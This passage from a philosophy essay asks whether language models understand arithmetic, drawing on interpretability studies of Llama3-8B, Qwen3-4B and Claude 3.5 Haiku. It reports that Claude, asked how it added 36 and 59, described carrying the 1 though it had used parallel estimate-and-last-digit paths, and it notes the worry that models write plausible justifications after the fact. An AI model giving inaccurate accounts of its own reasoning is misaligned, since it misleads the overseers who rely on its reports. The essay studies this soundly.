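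The choice between such descriptions made no difference to anything mental in the toy networks, but it might in language models if understanding requires a compact method. A model that uses one algorithm for all sums would then understand addition, while a model that uses thousands of separate rules would understand it less well or not at all.

We can't tell from the models' mistakes which description is right. Nikankin and colleagues contrast Llama3-8B's imperfect accuracy with the reliability of a genuine algorithm. But if Wen and colleagues are right about Qwen3-4B, a model can follow a general method and still make mistakes because the quantities it works with are noisy.

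Beckmann and Queloz think language models contain a "motley mix" of both kinds of mechanism, and that the better mechanisms don't always determine the output. In one case they cite, researchers found a circuit that correctly processes an argument's logical form, but other mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the premises can override it. They conclude that a model's good performance is weaker grounds for trust than a person's, because it doesn't show which mechanisms produced it. Even someone who thinks that behavior settles what a model believes therefore has a practical reason to care about mechanism.

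### When a model misdescribes its own method

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. The model uses parallel paths. Some estimate the size of the sum, while others work out its ending. In Beckmann and Queloz's account of 36 + 59, one path puts the sum near 92 and another determines that it ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. A further path gives the last two digits directly.

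When asked how it had added 36 and 59, however, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. Anthropic worries more generally that a model may reach an answer first and then write a plausible argument for it.

Anyone who relied on the model's own account would therefore get the procedure wrong. The best overall interpretation has to fit everything a system does, not just what it says about itself. Davidson's principle of charity tells the interpreter to assume that speakers are mostly right, but this doesn't require accepting the model's account of its procedure.

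Williams and colleagues argue that behavior can help reveal mechanisms, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, which is ten too low, but makes no such mistake with 32 + 57, where there is nothing to carry. A model that combined a bad estimate with the right last digit could be ten too high or ten too low on either sum. With enough errors, an interpreter could come to doubt the model's description of how it adds without looking inside the model, but a model that made no errors would provide no such evidence.

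The realist has a strong case about the procedure, because the internal paths determine how the model added, and the model's own description of its method has no special authority. But an interpretationist about mental states can accept this, because the procedure is not a belief.

The two views can agree about the belief that 36 + 59 is 95. If Claude has beliefs at all, it has this one, and so does a child who got the answer by carrying the 1. A realist who denied that they share this belief would face the grain objection again.

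It is harder to say whether Claude believes that it carried the 1. If it gave the same description whenever asked, and relied on it when answering further questions about its method, an interpretationist would have good reason to attribute that belief to it, though the belief would be false. A realist would look for an inner state that represents the model as having carried and does more than produce the sentence, since the model may be repeating how people usually explain addition. Tracing the paths that produce 95 isn't enough to settle this, because those paths do the addition. Researchers would also have to trace how the model produces the explanation.
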